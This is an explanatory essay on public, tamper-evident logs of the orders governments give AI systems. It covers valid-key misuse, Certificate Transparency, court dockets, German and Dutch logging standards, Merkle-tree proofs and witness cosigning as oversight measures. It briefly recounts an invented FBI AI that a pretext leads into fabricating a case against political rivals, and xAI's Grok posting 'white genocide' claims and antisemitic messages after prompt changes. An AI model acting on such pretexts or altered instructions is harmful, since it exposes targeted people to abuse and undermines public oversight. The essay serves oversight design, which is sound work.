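# Public logs of the orders given to powerful AI systems

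## What a public log adds to a signed order

A public log of AI orders is a record, open to outside readers, of the authorizations an institution gives its AI systems. An authorization is a signed instruction or grant of power that permits a system to act on the institution's behalf. For example, a police force might authorize its system to open an investigation, or a ministry might let an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) pay invoices up to a limit. The institution would add an entry for each authorization, and nobody, including the body that keeps the log, could change or remove an entry without leaving proof. The idea comes from website security certificates, which have gone into public logs of this kind for over a decade, and from courts, which have kept public lists of their cases and orders for much longer.

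People are interested in such records because they worry about what automation does to large organisations, especially governments. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, observes that soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to resist an abusive order, because they have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of a president's legal protections. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. An AI workforce built for obedience would not refuse, and it would leave fewer people who could testify afterwards about the order and its source.

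### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a system tell a genuine order from a forgery. Signing starts with a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a document. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing even a comma produces a different one. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to create two documents with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash can later check whether the document has changed.

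To sign an order, an official needs a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers. The official keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the order. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, and the check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and no character of the order has changed. The AI system also needs a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to which office, since a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't show who signed the order.

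A successful signature check proves only that someone who could use the private key signed this exact text. A thief can copy the key or take over the machine that holds it. An assistant or system administrator with access to that machine can sign an order that the official never saw. The official can also sign for a purpose that the office does not allow, for example by requesting a fraud review to get at a rival's accounts. These are all cases of valid-key misuse, in which an order passes every signature check but should not exist. Better key storage and a rule that two people must sign make theft and insider fraud harder, but they do less against the rightful holder, who may also choose the second signer.

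*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on democracy under automation, includes an invented story that shows how hard it is to stop the rightful holder. A president in 2030 tells the AI in charge of the FBI to build a case against his political opponents, and the AI refuses because the law forbids it. He tries again, claiming reason to believe that one rival is a terrorist working with an enemy, while AI systems in friendly foreign states fabricate the evidence. This time the AI agrees. Nothing in the wording of the second order marks it as improper, so neither a signature check nor training in the law catches it. But in the story every presidential request also goes into a queue for an AI controlled by Congress, which flags this one within moments. Fisher assumes that this second AI can see through a pretext, and a real reviewer may lack that skill.

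A log would not reveal the order's purpose either. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an auditor cannot determine what an approver understood or intended, even with every record. A log's more modest benefit is that people other than the signer learn that the order exists and can ask about it.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

The web had problems with the misuse of valid keys years before anyone gave orders to AI agents. When a browser opens a secure website, it receives a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that site's domain. The signer is a certificate authority, a company or public body on the browser's built-in list of trusted signers. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could sign a certificate for almost any domain.

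In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains. The signatures were valid because DigiNotar's own systems had made them. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and most of their browsers showed no warning. The fraud became known in late August, about seven weeks after the certificate was issued, when Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran. Chrome detected the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July but had not disclosed it. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, and it went bankrupt in September.

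Google was best placed to recognise the false certificate but had no way to learn that it existed. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers first set out in a 2013 standard, addresses this problem. Its project site describes it as a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs before issuing it, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari require at least two of these promises. The operator arranges the log's entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that exposes later tampering. Anyone may run a monitor, which reads the logs and alerts a domain's owner when a certificate for that domain appears.

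This system makes a certificate that browsers accept very hard to keep secret, but it doesn't stop an authority, or a thief inside one, from signing a false certificate. The roles carry over to AI orders fairly well, with one exception.

| On the web | For orders to AI systems |
|---|---|
| Certificate authority, which signs certificates | Official or body that signs orders |
| Log operator, which keeps the log and signs its state | Log operator, with the same task |
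| Browser, which rejects certificates without proof of logging | Gate, the component that checks an order before the AI system may act on it |
| Monitor, which looks for certificates that should not exist | Monitor, which looks for orders that should not exist |
| Domain owner, who knows which certificates are genuine | No single counterpart |

The web's system works because a false certificate always names a domain whose owner can recognise it as false. If an official's key is stolen, she can fill this role well enough by reading the log and finding an order she never gave. If she is the abuser, the person with the strongest motive to object is usually the target of the order, who may not know of it and could not recognise it from a terse log entry. Somebody else has to read the log on the target's behalf. The analogy is weakest here, and better cryptography does not fix the problem.

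### The court docket

Court dockets are an older model, and in some respects a closer one, because they record orders. A docket is the running list a clerk keeps for each case, with the case number, the parties, and a dated entry for each filing and ruling. A member of the public can read it and learn that a judge issued an order on a given day. When the court withholds a document, the docket will often still show that it exists, although practice on sealed matters varies.

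Certificates hold nothing secret, so the designers of certificate logs could publish everything. Many orders to a government's AI systems could not be published in full, but the court docket shows that an order's existence can be published without its contents. The docket's weakness is that it has no hashes or outside countersignatures, so readers must trust that nobody in the registry has altered or dropped an entry. In ordinary litigation that trust has some backing, because each side keeps its own copies of the papers and would complain, but an order to an AI system may have no opposing side to do this.

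### Authorizations and actions

An authorization log records who permitted what, while an action log records what the AI system then did. Most technical work on records for AI agents concerns action logs.

In an example Zhao constructs, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that a person approved beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. An auditor has the agent's own log, a log of grants from the server that issues them, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" under an employee's account, and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but no entry in the log of grants covers it. The auditor has to compare the logs to find the breach, because the agent's log alone looks like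 a record of human approval and the log of grants alone gives no sign that the email was sent.

The example also depends on the log of grants being complete. The auditor could not reach a verdict on another email because the firm had lost an hour of that log in a storage migration. Zhao therefore distinguishes integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (no entries are missing). Hashes and signatures protect integrity, but they cannot reveal an order that nobody entered. A log of orders needs another safeguard for completeness, most plausibly AI systems that refuse to act on an unlogged order.

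*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's request in the same form as a human user's, so an investigator cannot tell them apart. It recommends credentials that name both the person who authorized the action and the agent that performed it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) argues that proof of an agent's identity and of the power delegated to it does not show that a particular request met the applicable policy. For the same reason, a log entry such as "The agent may handle tax cases", which records only a delegation, would not let a reader judge whether the search of one person's file was proper.

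Beginning with authorizations still has practical advantages. One order can set off thousands of actions, so a log of orders should be far shorter than a log of actions. It should also be easier to publish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a complete log of an agent's work may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data it retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target for thieves.

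### Detection and prevention

A log helps people find misuse after somebody has signed the order, and perhaps after the AI system has carried it out. O'Keefe prefers a check beforehand. He proposes that Congress ban AI by default from a set of dangerous government functions, which might include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, and then approve particular systems by statute. He writes that prior approval "will be at least as important as retrospective review" because AI can act at such speed and scale. He argues for this most strongly where remedies after the fact are limited, as they are when the state has wrongly imprisoned or killed someone.

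LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that the prospect of later accountability deters AI agents less than it deters people. An agent that merely does what its principal intends would not, by default, fear prison, a ruined reputation or a congressional hearing. That is true of the agent, but a log of orders is meant to deter the human who signs them. That person can still fear all of these, unless their office gives them immunity or they expect to control the prosecutors. The log is therefore likely to deter middle-ranking officials and thieves who need secrecy the most, and officials at the very top the least.

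Under prior approval, Congress would approve a system, its users and its purposes, but an authorized user could still give that system an improper order afterwards. O'Keefe expects some approvals to come with reporting requirements, and a log of orders would be one way to meet them.

### Who has asked for such records

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains the proposal closest to a public log. It considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, and it asks AI developers to share who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. In high-stakes settings such as the military and AI research, a trusted group would receive this information and the public would get redacted versions. The group would include many of the developer's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as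 AI safety institutes. Independent auditors would check that the redactions are fair. Forethought would prefer to publish everything if coup risk were the only concern, but it accepts limits to protect national security and trade secrets and to reduce the risk of misuse.

The report also suggests using logs where a rule cannot separate good requests from bad ones. For example, training a model without safeguards may be legitimate safety research or a step towards a private army of obedient systems. One suggestion is to allow such dual-use work by default, log it, and later review it against the requester's official duties. This review addresses valid-key misuse because a valid signature does not show that the person had a legitimate reason to give the order.

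In a later policy list, Forethought recommends comprehensive logging of government AI use and designating the logs as federal records, which US agencies must preserve. It also recommends software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Forethought notes that AI companies cannot easily do this job because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. The entry on logging is a single line, with no description of what a record would contain or who could read it.

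Fisher describes the log with the widest coverage and the least openness. Congress's AI would see every input and output of the executive's AI systems, but the log is closed because, in his story, even senators see only what that AI flags.

US agencies already publish inventories of their AI use cases. Tech Policy Press' *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* defends these inventories as a way for people to challenge wrongful decisions, but they do not list the orders that officials give from day to day. Zhao reports that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The article covers the recording of events but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

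None of these works proposes a log of individual orders that anyone may read. No such proposal has turned up elsewhere, though a less visible one may exist. On present evidence, the parts of such a log have been tested, but nobody has specified the whole system or tried it on a government.

Technical work has moved faster. In *Right to History* (February 2026), Zhang wrote that transparency logs had never been used to record the actions of AI agents. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, keeps a log on the computer of the agent's owner, using the same hash structure as the web's certificate logs. It handled about 400 actions a second. But an owner with full control of the machine could rebuild the whole log, and the software records what an agent claims to have done without checking whether the agent did it. Zhang left a public verification service to future work.

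The claim no longer holds, at least for prototypes. By the end of May, Figuera (2026) had described Sello in *Notarized Agents*. In this protocol, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and sends it to a public transparency log. He measured it on a laptop, using a mock log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), from July, is closer to a log of authorizations because it records every decision to allow or refuse an agent's use of a tool in a hash chain. Operators can copy the latest hash to an outside transparency log. Without that copy, a privileged insider could rewrite the entire record unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), from September, anchors its audit trails on a blockchain.

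These systems record what agents did, or what a checkpoint in the software let them do, for the agent's owner or operator. A log of officials' orders to a state's AI system would record something different, for different readers. Even for the simpler purpose of recording agents' activity, Figuera puts the adoption of his protocol in 2026 at zero, because the services that would have to issue receipts have no reason to do so until a rule requires it.

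## Deciding which orders to record and what each entry says

An institution instructs its AI system at several levels. In a police force, for example, an officer types a question, a superior approves the investigation it belongs to, a technician writes the standing instructions that shape every answer, and someone else decides which officials may sign orders. The designer of a log has to choose which of these events to record. A log that records too much is unreadable, but an abuser can give orders at any level it leaves out.

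The example from here on is an invented police ministry. Each day, its staff send the AI system 200,000 prompts and its senior officials sign 60 mandates, which are orders that cover a task or a period. One mandate authorizes the system to search number-plate camera records for one investigation for 30 days.

### Prompts and mandates

Reading a log of every prompt would be much harder than storing it. At two kilobytes each, a day's 200,000 prompts would take up 400 megabytes, which costs next to nothing to store. But a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each prompt would need about 556 hours to read them all, so the ministry's overseers would have to employ some 70 people to keep up. One person could read the day's 60 mandates in five hours, at five minutes each.

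A program could read all the prompts instead, but the ministry still couldn't publish them, because they contain names, number plates and suspicions about people who may have done nothing wrong. A log of prompts would have to be a closed log, which only named overseers may read.

Prompts may still be worth keeping because one of them may contain the abuse. An officer working under the 30-day camera mandate could ask where his former wife's car was last night, and the mandate's entry would not change. It is probably best to publish the mandates and keep the prompts in a closed log, with each prompt labeled with its mandate's entry number. An inspector who doubts a mandate can then pull its prompts.

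This only works if the log's rules keep each mandate narrow, for example by limiting it to one investigation and a fixed number of days. Otherwise, the ministry could sign a yearly mandate for "all investigations", which would keep the log complete but make it worthless by replacing 60 entries a day with one a year.

### Standing instructions and Grok's published prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer or agency places before every conversation with an AI system. Suppose someone at the ministry added a line telling the system to omit police officers' private cars from all search results. The line would not appear in any mandate or in anything an officer typed, but it would affect every search. Such changes are rare and far-reaching, so each one should have a log entry with the hash of the full new text, the office that approved it and the reason. The ministry could often publish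 the text as well, apart from passages that would help criminals avoid the cameras.

xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, has published instructions of this kind after an incident of its own. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. The account began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI stated afterwards that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty at all hours.

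In July 2025, readers of xAI's published prompt files could see that the company had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect, and that it deleted the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. But xAI blamed the posts on other instructions, in code upstream of the bot, which had been live for about 16 hours. A week after the posts, xAI announced further changes to its prompts and again put the text on GitHub. It is unclear whether xAI has published every change since then.

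If a government log published only the file called "system prompt", outsiders could not check that the running system uses that file, and the file may not contain all the standing instructions that reach the model. Each entry should therefore cover all of those instructions, wherever they are in the software.

### Delegations and changes of key

An AI system often passes part of its work to another agent. To carry out the camera mandate, the ministry's system might start a second agent and give it limited permission to query one region's database. If nobody records this delegation, an investigator who later finds the second agent's queries may be unable to trace them to a human order. But a busy system could delegate thousands of times a day, and most of those delegations would only repeat part of an order that already has an entry.

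A workable rule is to publish a delegation when it passes from one institution to another or outlasts the task it was made for, and to keep the others in the closed log. Either way, the record should link to the parent order, and the delegated power should never exceed the parent's. If scope and expiry are recorded in a structured form, a program can check this by comparing the delegation with its parent.

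Changes in who holds a signing key are rare, and the log should record all of them so that readers can tell which office held a key on the day it was used. Without these entries, someone with access to the ministry's key list could register his own key in an official's name, sign an order with it, and remove the key the next morning without the log showing it. In sensitive units, where keyholders' names are secret, the public entry can name the office and a closed log can record the person's name.

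### What Germany plans to record

Germany's federal and state governments have worked through these choices in some detail, although for ordinary software. Their joint IT council, the IT-Planungsrat, published a plan with its decision 2026/16 for how programs get access to the shared services of public administration, such as mailboxes, payment systems and data exchange. The IT-Planungsrat's *Zielarchitektur föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (2026) comes in a short version and a long version of 246 pages. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

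The planners chose a transparency log to deal with the risk that somebody improperly changes a program's access rights. It would run on the open-source software Tessera and record three classes of event:

- Administrative acts in the central directory of programs. These include issuing or revoking the signed statement that identifies a program, blocking a program or an organisation, and withdrawing or restoring its access rights.
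- The history of the access rules. Each creation, change or deletion of a rule gets an entry, as does the version of the rules delivered to each point that applies them.
- Changes to identity data, such as an organisation's attributes, the level of confidence in them, and connections to outside identity services.

These correspond roughly to mandates, standing instructions and changes of keyholder. Nothing in the list corresponds to a prompt. The log would not record what happens at the individual services, such as a program fetching a particular file. The IT-Planungsrat's reason is that the services depend on the central data and cannot check it independently, so they would not detect tampering. The log protects that data, and each service decides what to record locally.

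The planners also leave out risk scores and other alerts from live monitoring. Alerts are judgements computed from events, and they make poor evidence because an outage or a changed setting can distort them. The log records only the raw events, and it runs separately from the alert channel so that a failure in one does not damage the other.

With the same scope, the police ministry's log would show that an official's team gained access to the camera records, but not which cars the team searched for. It would therefore reveal an improper grant of access, but not an improper search by a team with proper access.

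The planners decided to keep all information about people and organisations out of the central log, so anyone who needs to trace an act to a person would have to go to the local audit logs. In *Trust in Protocols, Not Institutions*, Lane (2026) praises this decision because the central log would hold hashes and signatures without the sensitive content, and he concludes that it satisfies European data protection law. The IT-Planungsrat, however, lists as unresolved which fields might contain personal data and how to reconcile the legal right to erasure with a log that nobody can erase. The format of an entry is also undecided. An entry that records the blocking of an organisation would probably have to refer to the organisation somehow, at least by a pseudonym or a hash.

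The planners insist that wrong entries stay, so the record would preserve mistaken and abusive administrative acts along with the rest. They say they chose this deliberately to keep acts traceable. The same rule suits orders to AI systems, because if officials could delete an entry by calling the order a mistake, they could hide abusive orders that way. An official who withdraws an order should add a second entry that revokes the first.

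The plan also has a useful rule for delegation. Public bodies often connect their programs to central services through an intermediary program. The plan requires an intermediary to have a separate registered identity and separate keys for each application it represents, and the responsible authority must approve each one. The IT-Planungsrat rejects a single identity that switches between applications while running, because it would be unclear on whose behalf a request was made. An AI agent that serves several police units poses the same problem, and separate credentials for each mandate would solve it.

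The log does not exist yet. According to a May 2026 presentation by Hoose and Altmann, *Föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur*, the project would begin with a demonstration that uses mock components, followed by a trial with one real service. The transparency log would come only in an extension of that trial. They put the cost at 500,000 euros for about nine months, and their roadmap marks the council's session of March 2027. Procurement, the main development work and migration would come after that. The plan leaves AI agents for separate work, though its planners think the signed program statements and access rules are a suitable basis for it.

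### One record per decision in the Netherlands

*Authorization Decision Log* (Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, 2026), a draft Dutch government standard, takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines a record for every decision to allow or refuse a request from one program to another. It was written for the standards collection of Logius, the government's digital services agency, which put version 1.0.0 out for consultation in April 2026.

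The standard uses "authorization" to mean deciding on a request, but here it means the order or grant of power that the decision relies on. When a program asks to read a file, a component called the policy decision point applies the rules and approves or denies the request. It must produce exactly one log record each time, even if it fails to reach a decision. It should also save the record before it releases the decision, so that a crash cannot leave an approved request unrecorded. Each record carries an identifier that stays the same as a request passes from one organisation to the next, so an investigator can join their logs.

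Hofman and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. In their example, a manager, Alice, tries to approve a holiday for her colleague Bob, and the system refuses because she has no authority to sign.

1. The record holds the request and the refusal.
2. It also identifies the exact version of the holiday rules in force.
3. It also points to the information used, here the personnel system's reply that Alice cannot sign.
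4. It also identifies the version and settings of the software that made the decision.

With the third level, an investigator can usually rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. The fourth level is meant to guarantee that they can. Each level takes more storage and effort than the one before, so Hofman and colleagues advise against using the highest one for everything. They also prefer storing references to data over storing copies, because this keeps records short. But if the personnel department deletes its old data, a record that refers to that data no longer explains the decision.

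The standard has no central log. Each organisation would manage its own log, restrict access to it, and use the log to record decisions about who may read it. A reader therefore has to trust that organisation far more than a reader of the German log would have to trust its operator.

A Dutch-style log would record every camera search at the police ministry, including the abusive ones. But replaying a decision only shows whether the software applied its rules correctly. If an official has signed a formally valid order to trace a journalist, the log would show each search under it as allowed, and each replay would confirm that result. Reviewers can't judge whether the order should have existed unless the log also has an entry for the order itself.

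### Two orders from the same official

On 3 March, the ministry's head of investigations signs the camera mandate, which concerns a series of warehouse burglaries. Two weeks later, the same official signs another order for a 30-day camera search, this time for the car of a journalist who has been reporting on the ministry. Both orders carry a valid signature and the second approval that the law requires.

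| Field | Burglary order, 3 March | Journalist order, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Head of investigations, key 31 | Head of investigations, key 31 |
| Power relied on | Police Data Act, section 14(2), version of 1 January | Police Data Act, section 14(2), version of 1 January |
| Purpose | Case 0418: find the van used in three warehouse burglaries | Case 0418: identify an associate |
| Scope | One vehicle (number hidden); 40 cameras in two districts; records since 1 February | One vehicle (number hidden); all 2,600 cameras in the country; records since 1 December |
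| Expiry | 2 April | 16 April |
| Approver | Duty prosecutor | Deputy head of investigations |
| Parent order | Entry 212: ministry's approval of the AI system for camera searches | Entry 212: ministry's approval of the AI system for camera searches |

The issuer field names an office and a signing key, and a reader can use the log's entries about keys to find out who was entitled to sign on the day of the order. The field for the legal power relied on includes the version of the law, for the same reason that the second level of the Dutch standard includes the version of the rules. The parent order field lets a reader check that the ministry had approved this use of the system and that the new order stays within that approval.

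Publishing the number plates named in orders could warn a burglar or expose a journalist. The public entry instead contains a cryptographic commitment, a string that hides the plate number but prevents the recorded number from being changed, so an inspector can later confirm which car the order named.

The journalist order looks odd even with the plate hidden. It covers the whole country and reaches back to December, and a subordinate of the issuer approved it. These details don't prove abuse, since a burglar may have associates who travel, but they give an outsider specific questions to ask and show an inspector which commitment to open first.

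### Vague purposes and the test for an entry

Suppose the ministry's form accepts "law enforcement" as the purpose, "number-plate records" as the scope and "a senior officer" as the approver. The two entries would then be identical except for their dates. Both would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing useful from either. Real logs of camera searches contain many purposes this vague.

A rule sorts all possible histories into permitted and forbidden ones. A log must let its reader tell the two kinds apart, a property that can be called compliance determinability. Let h stand for everything that happened, and V(h) for everything the reader can see of it, including any other records the reader may consult. The log has this property, for that rule and that reader, if no permitted history h and forbidden history h′ give V(h) = V(h′). If such a pair exists, a reader who sees that view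 cannot tell which of the two histories took place.

Who can check whether an order broke the rules depends on the rule. If the law limits camera searches to 30 days, anyone can check the dates, even in the vague entries. If the law forbids tracing a journalist without a judge's approval, the public can't check compliance even from the detailed entries, because the hidden plate could belong to a journalist or to a burglar's friend. An inspector who can open the commitment, look up the car's owner and find out her occupation can tell whether she is a journalist. To check a rule that the search must serve the stated investigation, the inspector also needs the case file, to see whether anything in it points to this car.

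The ministry can improve the purpose field by requiring a case number, an offence from a fixed list and a sentence on what the search should find. The case number helps most if someone other than the issuer, such as the prosecutor's office, keeps the case register. An official can still lie in all of these fields, but a specific lie is easier to disprove than a vague entry like "law enforcement".

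For rules that protect particular people, the form can include a direct question, for example whether the target is a journalist, lawyer or member of parliament. If the target is one, the head of investigations would have to answer "yes", which would trigger the requirement for a judge, or sign a false "no" that remains in the log. The public still couldn't tell whether a "no" was true, but the inspector could, and would have a signed false statement as evidence instead of only the unexplained choice of cameras in the original entry.

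The test also lets the ministry leave out a field if removing it never makes a permitted history look like a forbidden one to any reader who matters. For example, readers don't need the full text of the officers' prompts to check the 30-day limit, so that rule is no reason to publish them. But even well-designed fields fail the test if officials can give orders without logging them.

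## Building a record that its keeper cannot quietly rewrite

Suppose a newspaper starts asking about the journalist order of 17 March, and the head of investigations wants to change its log entry from "all 2,600 cameras in the country" to "40 cameras in two districts", or to delete it. In an ordinary database, a colleague with an administrator's password could do either in a minute. Certificate logs expose such changes by using a Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle proposed in 1979.

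### Eight entries in a tree

To keep the example small, we treat eight entries as the whole log, with the journalist order sixth. The construction below follows *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original standard for certificate logs. It uses SHA-256, a hash function whose output is always 32 bytes long.

1. The operator's software hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8. The journalist order's hash is h6.
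2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. For example, h5 and h6 give h56. Four hashes remain.
3. It pairs and hashes those four, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together to get a single hash, the root.

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
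    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
                             |
                      journalist order
```

The software puts one marker byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape, even when that number is not a power of two and the tree is lopsided.

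The operator then signs a checkpoint, which contains the root, the number of entries and, in certificate logs, the time. A checkpoint takes a few lines, however long the log is. The sample in *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, covers more than 20 million entries.

An inspector who has the text of the journalist order and a checkpoint can verify that the order is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, made up of h5, h78 and h1234. She computes h6 from the order, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the order is in the log. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

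A proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the length of the log adds only one hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. At 60 mandates a day, the police ministry would need about 45 years to log a million.

Proving that an entry is absent is much harder. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, that the proof needed to look up a particular certificate in this kind of tree grows in proportion to the log. To be sure that no order names a given case, someone has to check every entry or trust somebody who has.

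### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the operator had also signed a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the inspector kept it. The root at that time was the hash of h1234 and h56. When the log reaches eight entries, she asks for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints and receives h1234, h56 and h78.

She first combines h1234 with h56, which must give the old root. She then combines h56 with h78 and combines h1234 with the result, which must give the new root. Because she used the same h1234 and h56 in both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both versions of the log. By Laurie and colleagues' bound, a consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

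If the operator later changes the order's scope to 40 cameras, the altered entry has a different hash, so h56, h5678 and the root change too. The inspector's original text and inclusion proof still lead to the old root, which doesn't match the new checkpoint. The consistency proof also fails, because a single value of h56 has to produce both the old root and the new one, and neither the original value nor the altered one does. To satisfy both checks, the operator would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to find them.

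Deleting the order has the same effect. Entries 7 and 8 move up one place, so the sixth entry is no longer the one the old checkpoint covered. If the operator cuts off the end of the log instead, the new checkpoint covers fewer entries than the old one, which never happens when entries are only added.

These checks work only if someone outside the operator's control has kept an earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, the operator can rebuild the whole tree and sign the new root, and all the proofs will succeed. A checkpoint is short enough to print in a newspaper.

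### Two versions of the log

An operator can cheat without rewriting anything by keeping two trees from the start, which is called a split view. One contains the journalist order, and the operator shows it to the gate that checks orders for the AI system. The other has a harmless order in sixth place, and the operator shows it to the inspector and the public. Both trees grow properly and produce valid proofs. The tree alone cannot prevent a split view, because each proof only relates an entry or an old checkpoint to the version that one reader has seen.

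*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, by Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, describes a government that intercepts its citizens' web traffic with a false certificate and shows the certificate's log entry only to the victims. According to the paper, the only perfect evidence of such a fraud is two or more signed checkpoints that contradict each other, for example because they state the same number of entries but different roots. The difficulty is getting the contradictory checkpoints to the same person.

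One solution is gossip, in which readers exchange the checkpoints they have received. In the web protocols that Chuat and colleagues designed, a browser sends its checkpoint with an ordinary request to a website, which passes it on to later visitors. In the simpler version, each participant keeps only the largest checkpoint, after obtaining a consistency proof that links it to the smaller one. An operator with a split log cannot supply that proof. Failure to provide it would be a strong warning, but not conclusive evidence, as two contradictory checkpoints would be.

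Anyone can take part in gossip, but it detects a split view only afterwards, and an attacker who controls the victim's network connection can block it. Blocking is a serious risk for logs of orders to AI systems because the gate would probably run on the ministry's own network, where the ministry could stop the gate's checkpoints from reaching anyone outside.

The other solution is to have independent witnesses countersign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, developed a protocol for this called CoSi. Applied to a log of orders, each witness would remember the last checkpoint it signed, ask for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and refuse to sign if the proof fails. The gate would hold the witnesses' public keys and reject any checkpoint with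 too few valid signatures. It could do this without contacting anyone, so controlling its network would not help the ministry.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds between witnesses. On average, 8,192 witnesses signed a statement together in slightly over two seconds. Collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A log of state orders would need perhaps ten, so this simpler method would be enough. They added countersigning to Google's certificate log software with 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

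The witnesses could run quick automatic checks on entries they are allowed to read, such as whether the signing key was valid on that day, but they would not judge whether the police should be tracing a journalist. Syta and colleagues suggest collecting two signatures where checks may take a long time, one to confirm that the witness has seen a statement and another to confirm that the witness has validated it.

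### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose a log has n witnesses and the gate requires k signatures. An operator who wants the gate to accept two conflicting versions needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must sign both versions, which an honest witness would not do.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, 2k − n is 1, so the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two versions of the log signed. Suppose the witnesses are the supreme court, the audit office, the opposition, a press association and a foreign archive, and only the audit office is dishonest. The operator shows the true log to the court and the opposition, and the false one to the press association and the archive. The audit office signs both, so each version gets three signatures. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses.

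A stricter rule also makes it easier for witnesses to stop the log, either by refusing to sign or because their machines are down.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 5 | 3 |

Adding witnesses eases this trade-off. A 6-of-9 rule resists a split view as well as a 4-of-5 rule does, but it tolerates three absences instead of one. Syta and colleagues give the general rule that a log with 3f + 1 witnesses can withstand f dishonest ones if readers require 2f + 1 signatures.

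"Dishonest" witnesses here include those whose keys have been stolen and those coerced by a government. A witness can also sign a conflicting checkpoint by accident if it restores its computer from an old backup that has no record of the last checkpoint it signed.

Gossip is still useful alongside witnesses. In the 3-of-5 example, the court and the press association are both honest and hold contradictory checkpoints. If all witnesses publish what they sign, as Syta and colleagues recommend, anyone who compares those two checkpoints will discover the fraud.

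### Choosing the operator and the witnesses

The ministry shouldn't run the log of its own orders. A court registry, a national archive or an audit office could run it instead. Witnesses can expose an operator who rewrites the log, so the operator mainly needs to be competent. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, writes that browser makers generally prefer certificate logs run by stable organisations with experience of public internet services. They don't require a formal audit, because outsiders can observe whether a log is available and correct.

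An operator can still refuse or delay an entry. If AI systems wait for an order to be logged before they act on it, the operator could hold up the government's work. Having two or three logs run by different operators would reduce that power.

Witnesses need independence above all. Five agencies that answer to the same president are little better than one witness. The obvious candidates each have their own weaknesses:

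- **Courts** have legal authority and experience of keeping records, but a government that abuses its AI systems may also have captured the courts.
- **Parliament** can give seats to both the majority and the opposition. The opposition has the best motive to expose a fraud, and also a motive to paralyse the government by withholding its signature.
- **Press associations** have a motive to publish what they find, but they may lack the staff to protect a signing key for years.
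- **Foreign bodies**, such as another country's audit office, are the hardest for the government to coerce. The government may object to giving foreigners a veto over its orders.

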